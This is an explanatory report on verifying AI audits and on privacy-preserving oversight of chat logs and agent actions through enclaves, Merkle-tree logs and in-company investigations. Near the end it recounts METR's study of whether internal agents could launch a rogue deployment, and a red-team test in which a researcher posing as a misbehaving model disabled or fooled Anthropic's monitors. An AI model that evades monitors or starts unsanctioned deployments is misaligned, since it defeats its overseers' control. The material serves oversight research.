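Developers and auditors both have to trust the chip maker's firmware and signing keys. The security company Census Labs tested Nvidia-style confidential graphics chips in the cloud and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but that outsiders could not verify some of the firmware those steps rely on. It also found that customers could not divide one chip among several protected jobs, so even a small audit requires renting a whole chip. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes a private chat system that runs on AMD and Nvidia hardware, jokingly acknowledges this dependence with the line "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", a reference to the two companies' chief executives.

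Even an honest maker can sell a chip with a flaw. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported attacks on machines with current Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. On Intel machines they extracted attestation keys, and on AMD machines they recovered secret keys from software running inside the enclave. A person with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave until the chip maker found out and revoked the key. The attacks required physical access to a machine, and Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks. That is a fair description of the products, but it does little to reassure a developer deciding whether to send its weights to someone else's building.

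Other attacks don't require physical tampering. A program leaves traces in the hardware it shares with others, such as the timing of its work, and a cloud operator may be able to learn something from them without reading the encrypted memory. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues studied such leaks in Intel's enclaves. They note that most deployments exclude these leaks from the threats they defend against, which leaves the problem to application programmers who lack practical tools even to measure it.

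Chip makers can fix some flaws with new firmware. Trask and colleagues explain that the firmware's version number is bound into the chip's signing key, so an auditor can refuse any machine running firmware older than a version she chooses. She can't do much about a flaw that has no fix.

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but provides "significant defence-in-depth". ANSSI does not consider it sufficient on its own to secure a whole system, and advises customers to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost of development. For an AI audit, this is a reason to keep the contracts, guards and background checks that an enclave might seem to replace.

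Who hosts the enclave matters a great deal because the cheapest known attacks need physical access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes three deployments that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might accept one of them. If the developer hosts the machine, it already has the weights, so a broken enclave endangers the confidentiality of the auditor's tests and the integrity of the result. If the auditor hosts it, a broken enclave endangers the weights, which are worth far more to a thief than the tests. A neutral data centre keeps both parties away from the hardware, but both must then trust its staff.

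**The attestation service.** A remote user can't see where a chip is, and an ordinary hardware report doesn't include its location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that a cloud company's own attestation is useful mainly as a promise that the enclave is in a guarded data centre, not an attacker's laboratory. But it calls Microsoft's service a "proprietary black box", because users have to trust Microsoft's signature and can't check the hardware's own report. AVERI was in a similar position with Google. The post favours a "Proof of Cloud", which would let outsiders confirm where an enclave is running without the cloud company's help.

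**Auditors and developers must trust whoever wrote any code that nobody else has read.** Inspection makes this problem worse than it was in the double-blind pilots. An inspection tool runs beside the weights, so the developer will want to read or restrict it. If the developer serves its model with private software, it may have to write the tool itself, and then the auditor has to trust that the activations she receives are real. A rigged tool could return activations from a better-behaved model. She can test for this by altering activations and checking whether the model's answers change as they should, which makes the fraud harder but doesn't rule it out.

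The audit also depends on the security of the environment where engineers build the software. A 2025 white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs includes the development and build environment among the components of a confidential system. If an intruder alters the code before anyone computes its hash, the attestation will correctly identify the altered version.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

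A developer could pass all these checks and then serve the public a different model. The design by Schnabl and colleagues closes this gap by checking the model's hash in the enclave that serves the public, but that works only if the service runs on chips with enclave features. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet have these features. Frontier developers increasingly run their models on several clouds and kinds of chip, so an audit on one Nvidia machine may not cover the hardware that serves most users.

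Comparing hashes of the weights can also flag trivial changes and miss important ones. Storing the same weights in a different number format changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost identically. A developer can change what users experience by editing the system prompt, the safety filters or the tools the model may use, none of which alters the weight hash, so the audit record needs to identify those parts too.

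Where the public service has no enclaves, an auditor can compare its answers with those from the tested copy. If the developer sent 1% of requests to a different model at random, about 300 checks would give her a 95% chance of reaching that model at least once, but she would still have to recognise it. Different chips round numbers differently, so two copies of the same model won't always agree. She has to allow some margin for this, and a developer could hide a small change within it. The checks also have to look like ordinary traffic, or the developer could send them all to the audited model.

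Even if the audited model is the one deployed, the audit covers it only until the next update. A developer that changes its model every few weeks has to repeat the audit each time or agree with the auditor beforehand on which changes are too small to require a new one.

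## Can overseers learn from user conversations without reading them?

An audit tests a model on questions that somebody thought to ask. Conversations with real users show what people ask and how the model replies, and large developers hold millions of them. These conversations also contain details of people's illnesses, debts and business plans. Several developers have therefore built tools that summarise conversations in bulk, so that staff don't have to read them. Google has gone further for some phone features, processing users' data on machines designed to prevent its staff from reading it.

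### What the logs show

Some misuse is visible only when someone compares many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic found a group of automated accounts asking its model Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a spam operation, and Anthropic closed the accounts.

Overseers can also use logs to find where safeguards fail. Anthropic's safety filters often wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic forbids.

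Overseers can also find out where bad advice could do the most harm. Anthropic reports that researchers at Stanford University studied about 250,000 Claude conversations and found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of them. People did this most when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Overseers can tell from a log that the advice was wrong, but usually not whether the user followed it.

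### Why removing names is not enough

In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches after replacing users' names with numbers. Reporters from the New York Times soon traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia, who had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname. People often reveal more in chats than in searches, because they explain their circumstances to get a useful answer.

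A few ordinary details can identify someone. Suppose a chat reveals the user's town (50,000 people), age (shared by one resident in 80) and occupation (shared by one in 200). If age and occupation are unrelated, about three residents fit. Mehta (2026) points out in *CanaryBench* that software that searches for fixed patterns, such as email addresses, misses descriptions like a developer in a named city who wrote about their start-up on a certain date.

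Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) takes three tests of anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information about that person held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about them. A full conversation can easily fail all three tests even with the name removed.

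### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other newspapers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy commitments. The order stopped applying to new chats on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved.

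The newspapers had meanwhile asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal to provide a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025 Wang instead ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued that over 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang held that chats without any newspaper text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. In December she refused to reconsider, citing the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and the protective order, which restricts what the newspapers' side may do with the logs. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

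OpenAI's offer resembled structured transparency, since the newspapers would have received search results instead of the whole dataset. But OpenAI, the defendant, would have run the searches. The court's solution relies heavily on the protective order, because removing names from 20 million conversations does not make them anonymous. It also shows users that a court order can override a company's promise to delete their chats.

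### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, uses AI models to do the reading. It works in six steps.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Each answer is called a facet.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the answers into clusters.
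3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those graded 1 or 2.
6. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse.

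Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 in 2024.

The tool protects users' privacy much less in safety investigations than in research. Anthropic's staff see only the clusters when they use it for research. But an investigator who finds a spam network needs to know which accounts to close, so for safety investigations Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can then link results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

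In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies. Each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's staff first reviewed every cluster and altered or removed less than 5% of them in each study, mostly to hide how users had bypassed safeguards. Researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results, with $1,000 of Claude credits. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

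### Where summaries leak

Mehta tested a cruder kind of summary, which quotes example conversations. He planted contact details and other recognisable phrases in 3,000 invented chats. In 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted phrases, the summary revealed at least one of them. He then published only clusters of at least 25 chats and deleted anything that matched a list of patterns. This stopped every leak he measured but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The test favoured the filter, because Mehta's list included patterns for the phrases he had planted.

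Clio avoids direct quotation, but an attacker can still make it leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding chats designed to draw a victim's medical history into a published summary. They mixed 100 invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats on other subjects, and assumed the attacker knew each victim's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attacker extracted the illness in 17% of cases and made no wrong guesses. The extraction rate reached 65% with the weakest of the four model families tested.

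The attack succeeded less often as the dataset grew. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against 26 of 100 victims when the dataset held 1,000 chats, but only 2 when it held 100,000. Clio's privacy check passed all 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted an illness, and gave over half of them the top privacy grade. The checking model's reasoning was that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common facts, but someone who already knows a 47-year-old man with those symptoms may recognise him.

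Anthropic considers planted chats a possible but impractical threat, because outsiders don't know in advance when a study will sample conversations or what it will ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know this. Random sampling protects most individuals. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker needs to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into it, and the chance that it includes a particular chat by the victim is still only one in 1,000. The Imperial College team could not test this attack because the team worked from finished clusters.

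### Adding a mathematical guarantee

Google researchers built a version with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. Their system, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), adds random noise when it forms clusters and measures their size. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system counts the keywords, adds noise again, and passes only the most frequent ones to the model that writes the summary. That model never receives a conversation, so nothing it writes can weaken the privacy guarantee.

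This protection removes a lot of detail. Without noise, the summaries covered 91% of the topics that an ordinary Clio-like system found. Coverage fell to 72% at the loosest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest, which kept about 300 of some 3,700 clusters. Even the strictest setting is fairly loose. Its separate privacy budgets add up to an ε of about 5, which means one conversation can make a result up to 148 times more likely. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so it is weaker for someone who chats every day.

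Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at an ε of 25, an even looser setting. The attacker's confident guesses were right 15% to 51% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz, who works at Google, helped write both papers, so he has a stake in the comparison. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of how people make images with AI, cites two newer systems, SHIP and CALLIOPE. CALLIOPE does not use the embeddings that Clio and Urania use to group conversations.

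### What summaries cannot show

Grouping conversations hides rare events, including the most serious ones. Suppose a model encourages self-harm once in every million conversations, on a service with ten million a day. A study of 250,000 conversations would contain a quarter of a case on average. A study of the whole day would contain ten, which is still below a minimum cluster size of 50, so the system would drop them or merge them into a larger cluster whose summary might not mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour never occurs.

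Minimum sizes also remove small groups of people from the results. Microsoft's study of its Bing Copilot chatbot, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), left out every country with fewer than 50 users in its data. That protects those users, but a regulator in one of those countries would learn nothing from the study about how the chatbot treats them.

The size of a cluster is also a poor measure of how common a problem is. Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked to name a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Its summaries may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The 94% accuracy figure applies to topics, not to judgements about a model's behaviour. To count conversations, Anthropic recommends sorting them into fixed categories. This gives more consistent counts but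 finds only problems that someone has written a category for.

Mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can compare a summary with the chats behind it. The three outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could check the results. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had made them misleading. An overseer could reduce this problem by having a few vetted people read a random sample of chats, though the users in that sample would lose some privacy.

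### Private inference

All these tools start with conversations that the provider can read. Private inference is designed to stop the provider from reading them while the model is working. The user's device encrypts a message so that only an enclave can open it. The model answers inside the enclave, which encrypts the reply before sending it back.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes two things users would want to check. One is that the program receiving their messages is the AI service and not a malicious imitation. The other is that the software does not save or log their messages in a way that lets someone read them later. Users who can't check this have to trust the model's owner, however good the hardware is.

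Google's Private AI Compute applies the idea to phone requests that need a larger model than the phone can run. The servers that receive a request, direct it and check the reply run in enclaves. The model runs on Google's own AI chips. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 working days on the project, but they did not examine the phone apps or the AMD-based enclave platform.

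The reviewers concluded that users get strong protection from a rogue employee. One of the flaws they found was that timing differences might, in some conditions, reveal who had sent a request. They thought this would be hard to exploit, and Google said that the volume of other users' traffic made it harder. But Google as an organisation could still extract users' data, because it builds the chips and controls the system that decides which servers to trust. The reviewers knew of no commercially reasonable way to remove that power. Google was publishing fingerprints of its server software at the time, but outside experts could not yet inspect the attestations.

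### Monitoring conversations that nobody can read

If private inference works as intended, a provider can't search past conversations for misuse. It can't compare accounts to find a spam network, as Anthropic did, or give an investigator the chat that preceded a death. Users can hand over their own copies, but someone planning a crime has no reason to.

Zero-retention contracts, under which a provider agrees not to store a business customer's messages after answering them, create a simpler version of this problem. The provider can still filter each message as it arrives, because it handles the text in readable form. Anthropic excludes organisations with these contracts from Clio, including its safety runs. The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs also did not cover zero-retention customers. An investigator would have to get the records from the customer, if it had kept them.

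| Arrangement | Can the provider read a message while answering it? | What remains for an investigator? | What does the user rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | Yes | The full log, until the provider deletes it | The provider's policies and the courts |
| Zero-retention contract | Yes | Little or nothing held by the provider | The provider keeping its promise |
| Private inference | Not if the enclave holds | Only what the enclave's software saves or sends out | The hardware, and whoever checks the software |

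A provider could run the monitoring inside the enclave. Google already does part of this by using an enclave to check each reply for policy violations and copyrighted text before the user receives it. A provider could also run an approved classifier that sorts conversations into categories, and let only the totals for each category leave the enclave. Attestation would show if the provider replaced the classifier with one that looked for something else, such as political opinions. But people need to know what a classifier looks for before they can approve it, and publishing the details would help others evade it. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could instead read the classifier and approve its fingerprint.

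Sending out individual warnings is harder to justify. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, and a classifier catches every case but wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations a day, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If staff read everything it flagged, about 99% of what they read would come from people who had done nothing wrong. The enclave could wait for several flags on the same account before telling anyone, but it would then miss someone who needed only one conversation to do harm.

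Investigating a conversation later requires a record of it. A provider could keep an encrypted log and split the key, so that it could open a conversation only if, say, a court and an independent trustee agreed. Users would then have to trust the key holders, and litigants would ask for the log because it can be opened.

An investigator might not need to read the log herself. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) propose running a model inside an enclave to answer other people's questions about private text. A monitor checks each answer and rewrites any that reveal sensitive details. They report negligible leakage in tests that included hostile questions, but they did not design the system for monitoring misuse. Clio's privacy check, which also relied on a model to spot sensitive details, missed every leak in the attack by Annamalai and colleagues.

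Such a model could read every conversation and find a single case that clustering would drop. But if a user has died or is planning an attack, the investigator needs the identity that the monitor should conceal. The provider and its overseers would have to decide in advance which emergencies justify identifying someone and who may order it.

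## How can the actions of AI agents be recorded and inspected?

A chat log records what a user typed and what the model replied, while an agent's log also records what the agent read and did on the user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a work trip for herself and a colleague. The agent searches her email for the dates, finds the colleague's passport number in an attachment, signs in to an airline's website and pays with a company card. A full log of the job links her instruction to the emails, the passport number, the login credentials and the payment, so it includes personal data about a colleague who may never have used an AI agent himself.

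*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that if agents take over many human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. It may also be easier to collect than information from users directly, because an agent's operator, the company that runs it, often runs agents for many people and can see everything those agents do.

Overseers still need such records to work out who caused a problem. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Unless someone can link the three agents' records, she can't show which agent went wrong.

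### What a useful record contains

Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted their design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal has no official standing so far. Their sample record describes an agent adding an event to a user's calendar.

| Part of the record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | agent-42 |
| Principal (the person or organisation it acts for) | user-123 |
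| Authority | May write to the calendar until 11:00 |
| Action | Create an event in the calendar service |
| Time | 10:00 on 14 May 2026 |
| Links | The instruction that led to the action, and a number shared by every record of the same job |

The sample has no field for the result, because the calendar service would record that separately. Other records cover the user's instructions and approvals, changes to the agent's permissions, and any authority it passes on. In one example, agent-42 lets a second agent send email until 10:30.

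*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a more advanced IETF draft. An IETF working group adopted it, and a new version replaced it in September 2026. Kasselman and colleagues require seven items in each log, including the agent, its principal, the tool it used, the action it requested and whether the system allowed it. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that the list leaves out the details of the action, so an auditor could learn that the agent had permission to send an email but not who the recipient was.

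Under the draft, a user's confirmation in the agent's own chat window, such as answering yes to "Shall I send this?", doesn't count as authorisation by itself. A separate authorisation server has to issue a permission that others can verify. For purchases, Kasselman and colleagues cite two other protocols, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Under AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy, so a bank can later compare the purchase with the mandate.

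All these records depend on telling agents apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID combines a unique identifier with facts about the instance, such as its safety certificates, past incidents and the agent that created it. If someone's agent launched hundreds of others to run an influence campaign, investigators could trace them all to the first one. Other parties would see only the facts they need. A website might see the certificates, for example, while only a government authority could see the user's name.

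An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. The operator also has to bind an agent's ID to each of that agent's outputs to stop an attacker from using it for another agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users.

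### How a tamper-evident log works

An operator that keeps its own log could quietly edit it after an accident. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect such edits without reading the log.

1. The operator adds a secret random number to each entry and computes its hash, or fingerprint.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the root, remains. The whole structure is a Merkle tree.
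3. It publishes the root or gives it to an outside body, with the date.
4. To open an entry later, it gives the auditor that entry, its random number and the few other hashes she needs to recompute the root. If her result matches the published root, the entry was in the log on that date.

With four entries A, B, C and D, the operator hashes A with B and C with D, then hashes the two results together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator shows the auditor entry C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other three entries.

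Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels has room for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so proving that one entry among a million was in the log takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes. A proof for a log of a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A simpler design is the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, each log entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry breaks every later link. This works well for an auditor who has the whole log, but proving that one early entry belongs to a chain of a million could take nearly a million hashes, or 32 megabytes. An operator with full control can also rewrite the whole chain, so someone outside has to keep a copy of its latest hash.

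Hash chains and Merkle trees are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on dating documents. *Right to History* (2026) describes how Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

### An unaltered record can still be false

A matching hash shows that nobody changed an entry after the operator published the root, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging agents, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

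The harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never written in 14 others. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete even when no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model requests several tools at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its logs were missing tool requests in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

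Careful reading often misses changes to a log. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, an AI reader noticed 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Comparing each log with a second record worked far better. The team kept this record of the messages between the harness and the model outside the harness's control. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. However, the researchers controlled the computers in this test, and a real operator might also control whoever keeps the second record.

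Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm with an attachment. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't tell which without another record, such as one showing which program sent the email. One proven violation would disprove the firm's claim, but confirming it requires independent evidence covering every email. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

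The second record therefore has to come from a service the agent has to use, such as a bank, a mail server or the system that grants permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz build their design around such records. They acknowledge that it fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties conspire.

### Opening only the relevant entries

An operator can prove it kept a log without publishing what its agents did. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of each conversation with an outside body and keeping the text elsewhere. If the record must include the text, the operator can encrypt it so that only a named auditor can read it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts every entry's contents by default and lets the operator disclose entries one at a time.

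The same approach can show how an organisation reached a decision without revealing its model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to it. For each application, an enclave signs a record containing the result and hashes of the file, the model and the scoring rules. An appeal board can use this record to check that the agency used the declared model on the right file, but not that the score was fair.

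Personal data can be deleted from a log without preventing auditors from verifying it. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash of each entry covers a fingerprint of the contents rather than the encrypted contents, so the operator can erase the contents after a set period. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the system decided, but investigators can no longer read what the agent wrote.

Even when the contents of a record are hidden, registering its hash shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. The number that links the records of a job also lets every service involved connect the user's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different number, or replacing the number when a job passes from one company to another. Someone then has to keep a list that matches the numbers, and an investigator needs access to that list to follow the job.

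Chan, Ezell and colleagues recommend giving each overseer the least detailed records that meet its purpose. A regulator studying trends might get only statistics. An investigator could get records that name users after showing a compelling need, with an independent adjudicator's approval if necessary. The law could require a warrant for access to these named records, or grant access automatically after a serious incident. Splitting the decryption key between a court and independent trustees would enforce the rule by technical means without giving an operator under investigation a veto.

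Selective disclosure also lets an operator hand over only the favourable entries. A Merkle proof shows that an entry was in the log, but not that the operator disclosed all the relevant ones. The proof also shows the entry's position, so an auditor who demands entries 5,000 to 5,200 will notice if one is missing. For this check to work, the auditor needs the right to choose the range.

### Central storage or storage by each operator

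If all operators send their records to one place, an overseer can follow a job across companies and notice many agents attacking the same target. But a single breach could expose all of them, and a government could search the records for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Leaving the records with operators limits both dangers, but investigators then have to collect records from each company, and some may be missing. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that letting each operator store its own agents' records requires more trust in that operator than using an independent store.

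People who run agents on their own or rented computers may have no outside operator to keep a log. Chan, Ezell and colleagues consider asking cloud companies and online services to help, since large groups of agents need both. They warn that a few cloud companies serve most of the market, so monitoring those companies' customers would mean monitoring much of society.

As a compromise, operators could keep the contents while an outside body keeps only the roots. If 1,000 operators each sent one root an hour, the outside body would receive 768 kilobytes a day and learn nothing about any user. An operator could still falsify an entry before sending the next root, but would have less than an hour to do so. This arrangement doesn't help an overseer find patterns across companies, because she can't search hashes for suspicious behaviour.

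### The US stock market's audit trail

American securities regulators chose to store trading records centrally. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% in under an hour, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Regulators then had to piece together trading data from separate systems that were often incomplete or late. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator to plan a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It tracks each order for shares or listed options from the customer through every broker and exchange, even when brokers split it or combine it with others.

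The CAT has always kept customers' personal details apart from their trades, which carry only a customer code. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) describes how, since 2020, the system has created these codes without collecting Social Security numbers. The broker converts the customer's Social Security number into a hash, and a separate part of the CAT converts the hash into the final code. An investor gets the same code at every broker, but the brokers never learn it.

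The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, objected that the first step is easy to reverse. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a thief could hash all of them and look for a match. Adding a fresh random number each time, as a tamper-evident log does, would prevent this. But the same investor would then get a different code with every report, and the CAT's operators replied that they need the hashes to recognise returning customers. They keep the hashes in an isolated database that very few staff can access.

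SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, raised the broader objection that once a regulator connects a person to a code, it can follow all of that person's trading indefinitely, even without evidence of wrongdoing. The SEC answered that rules on access and logging were reasonably designed to prevent misuse.

In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report names, addresses and birth years for most individual customers. Hackers could use stolen details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts, according to the announcement in Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025). In January 2026, the SEC extended the change to foreign customers and companies and required the CAT to delete the details it already held.

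Regulators can still follow one customer across all markets and brokers. If they already have a suspect's Social Security number, they can enter it to find the suspect's code and trades. Finding the name behind a suspicious trade now takes longer, because they have to ask the broker. They also have to ask the broker for most companies' names, because fewer than 1% of the 4.2 million American companies and other legal entities in the database have the international identifier that would reveal their names. In return, a breach would expose much less. The change was projected to save only $12 million, compared with a 2025 budget that the SEC put at about $249 million.

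The remaining codes are still disputed. In July 2026, the American Securities Association renewed its call to remove retail investors' identifiers, as Randall (2026) reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers*. The association cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files, which showed that the regulator itself could lose sensitive data. In November, the SEC nevertheless proposed taking direct control of the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Congress would fund the CAT, which would collect substantially the same trade data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

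A similar system for AI agents could hold coded identities centrally and leave names with the operators. An overseer could see that 700 agents had attacked one company, and only then ask who ran them. But while a trade fits into fixed fields, such as price and quantity, an agent's emails and documents can identify people even without the user's name. The central database would therefore be much safer if it held only fixed fields, such as the agent's coded identity, the time, the type of action and the service used, and left the text with the operator until an investigator showed a reason to read it.

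## What happens when investigators enter AI companies by agreement?

In 2026, several leading AI developers invited investigators in to read sensitive records kept on the companies' own computers. No law required this, so the companies negotiated what the investigators would see and what they could publish. METR has described the terms of several such visits. It is funded by donations, and its policy is to take no payment for these assessments, though the companies give it free use of their models. A company therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can decline to invite METR back.

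### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents working inside AI developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed whole companies between 16 February and 16 March, instead of testing one model before its release, so that it could repeat the exercise regularly. METR describes a procedure with five steps.

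1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.
2. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
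5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor corrections and additions in response, but did not need their approval.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have protected it against a determined effort to shut it down.

The access let METR publish conclusions without revealing the secrets behind them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), for example, METR used information about the models' architecture to establish that none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Monitoring the written reasoning is therefore likely to work. Readers don't see the architecture, so they have to trust that METR understood it correctly.

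Investigators working inside a company could also run tests that were impossible from outside. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the equivalent of a model's reasoning. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week test at OpenAI, published in October.

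The terms of the Frontier Risk Report made it easier for companies to take part, but each cost the reader something.

A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, which protected trade secrets and let it disclose an embarrassing incident without being named. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so its report gives little indication of which one monitors its agents worst.

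Like the later report on the Hugging Face attack, this one opens with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. METR uses this statement to tell readers whether the gaps matter, but METR alone judged what was important. METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals.

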